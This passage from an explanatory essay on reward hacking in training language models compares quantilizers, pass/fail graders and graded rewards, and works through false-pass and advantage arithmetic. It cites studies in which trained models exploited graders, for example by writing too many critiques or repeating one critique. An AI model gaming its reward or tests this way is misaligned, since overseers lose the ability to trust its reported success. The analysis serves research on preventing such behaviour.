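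A quantilizer, which Taylor proposed in 2016, deals with this by picking a random policy from the best n%, as Skalse and colleagues summarise it. The safety of the result depends on what was in the pool. Suppose the pool is the range of things a careful person might do, and one option in 1,000 is disastrous. A random choice from the top 10% can then be disastrous at most 1% of the time, even if every disastrous option scores well. A choice from the top 1% could be disastrous up to 10% of the time. A maximiser picks a disastrous option whenever it scores highest, however rare such options are.

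Skalse and colleagues note that a reward that scores the best policies equally may have a similar effect. The similarity is close with a pass/fail grader. In theory, training with a small KL penalty would produce the filtered model, which samples at random from the top fraction p of the starting model's outputs, where p is the grader's pass rate.

The false-pass arithmetic therefore also gives the share of such a quantilizer's answers that are wrong. With a false-pass rate of 2%, that share is 2% when the true pass rate is 50%, and two thirds when the true pass rate is 1%. This is still better than the gradient training in the earlier table, which ended with wrong answers making up 98% of the passes. Quantilizing limits how much selection can magnify a rare cheat, but on a hard task so few answers pass that the limit still allows a lot of magnification.

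### Is the cutoff to blame, or the grader?

None of these experiments shows that a cutoff causes more cheating than a graded reward would. A fair test would train some models on the raw score from a flawed measure of quality and others on the same score with a cutoff, then compare how often each group cheats. The studies of faulty graders vary the grader's errors but keep the reward pass/fail. Sahoo's comparison of binary and graded rewards also changed what the grader measured.

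Graded rewards don't prevent cheating. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a small language model scored answers to school mathematics problems from 1 to 5, and the model being trained exploited those scores unless the trainers added a KL penalty or a similar restraint. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes a model trained to write critiques like those of human reviewers. When the reward measured how many of the reviewers' points it covered, the model wrote far too many critiques. After the researchers switched to a measure that also penalized irrelevant points, the model eventually kept repeating the same critique.

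*What Broke & Why* (2026) argues that the risk of reward hacking depends on how closely the score tracks the goal. Overlap with a correct box is safe by this standard, but word overlap with a reference answer is less safe, because a text can share many words with the reference without answering the question. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) points out that each part added to a reward also gives the model something new to exploit.

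A pass/fail cutoff could make reward hacking either less or more likely than a graded reward would. A cutoff gives no reward for a trick that improves a failing answer slightly, so a model can't build up to a full cheat through small rewarded steps, as it can with a graded reward. But on a hard task, a cutoff may leave the cheat as the only rewarded answer. In a group of eight with one cheat and seven honest failures, the cheat gets an advantage of +2.65 and each honest attempt gets −0.38. If a graded reward gives the honest attempts between 0.2 and 0.6 and the cheat 1, the cheat's advantage is still +2.27, but the best honest attempt's rises to +0.50.
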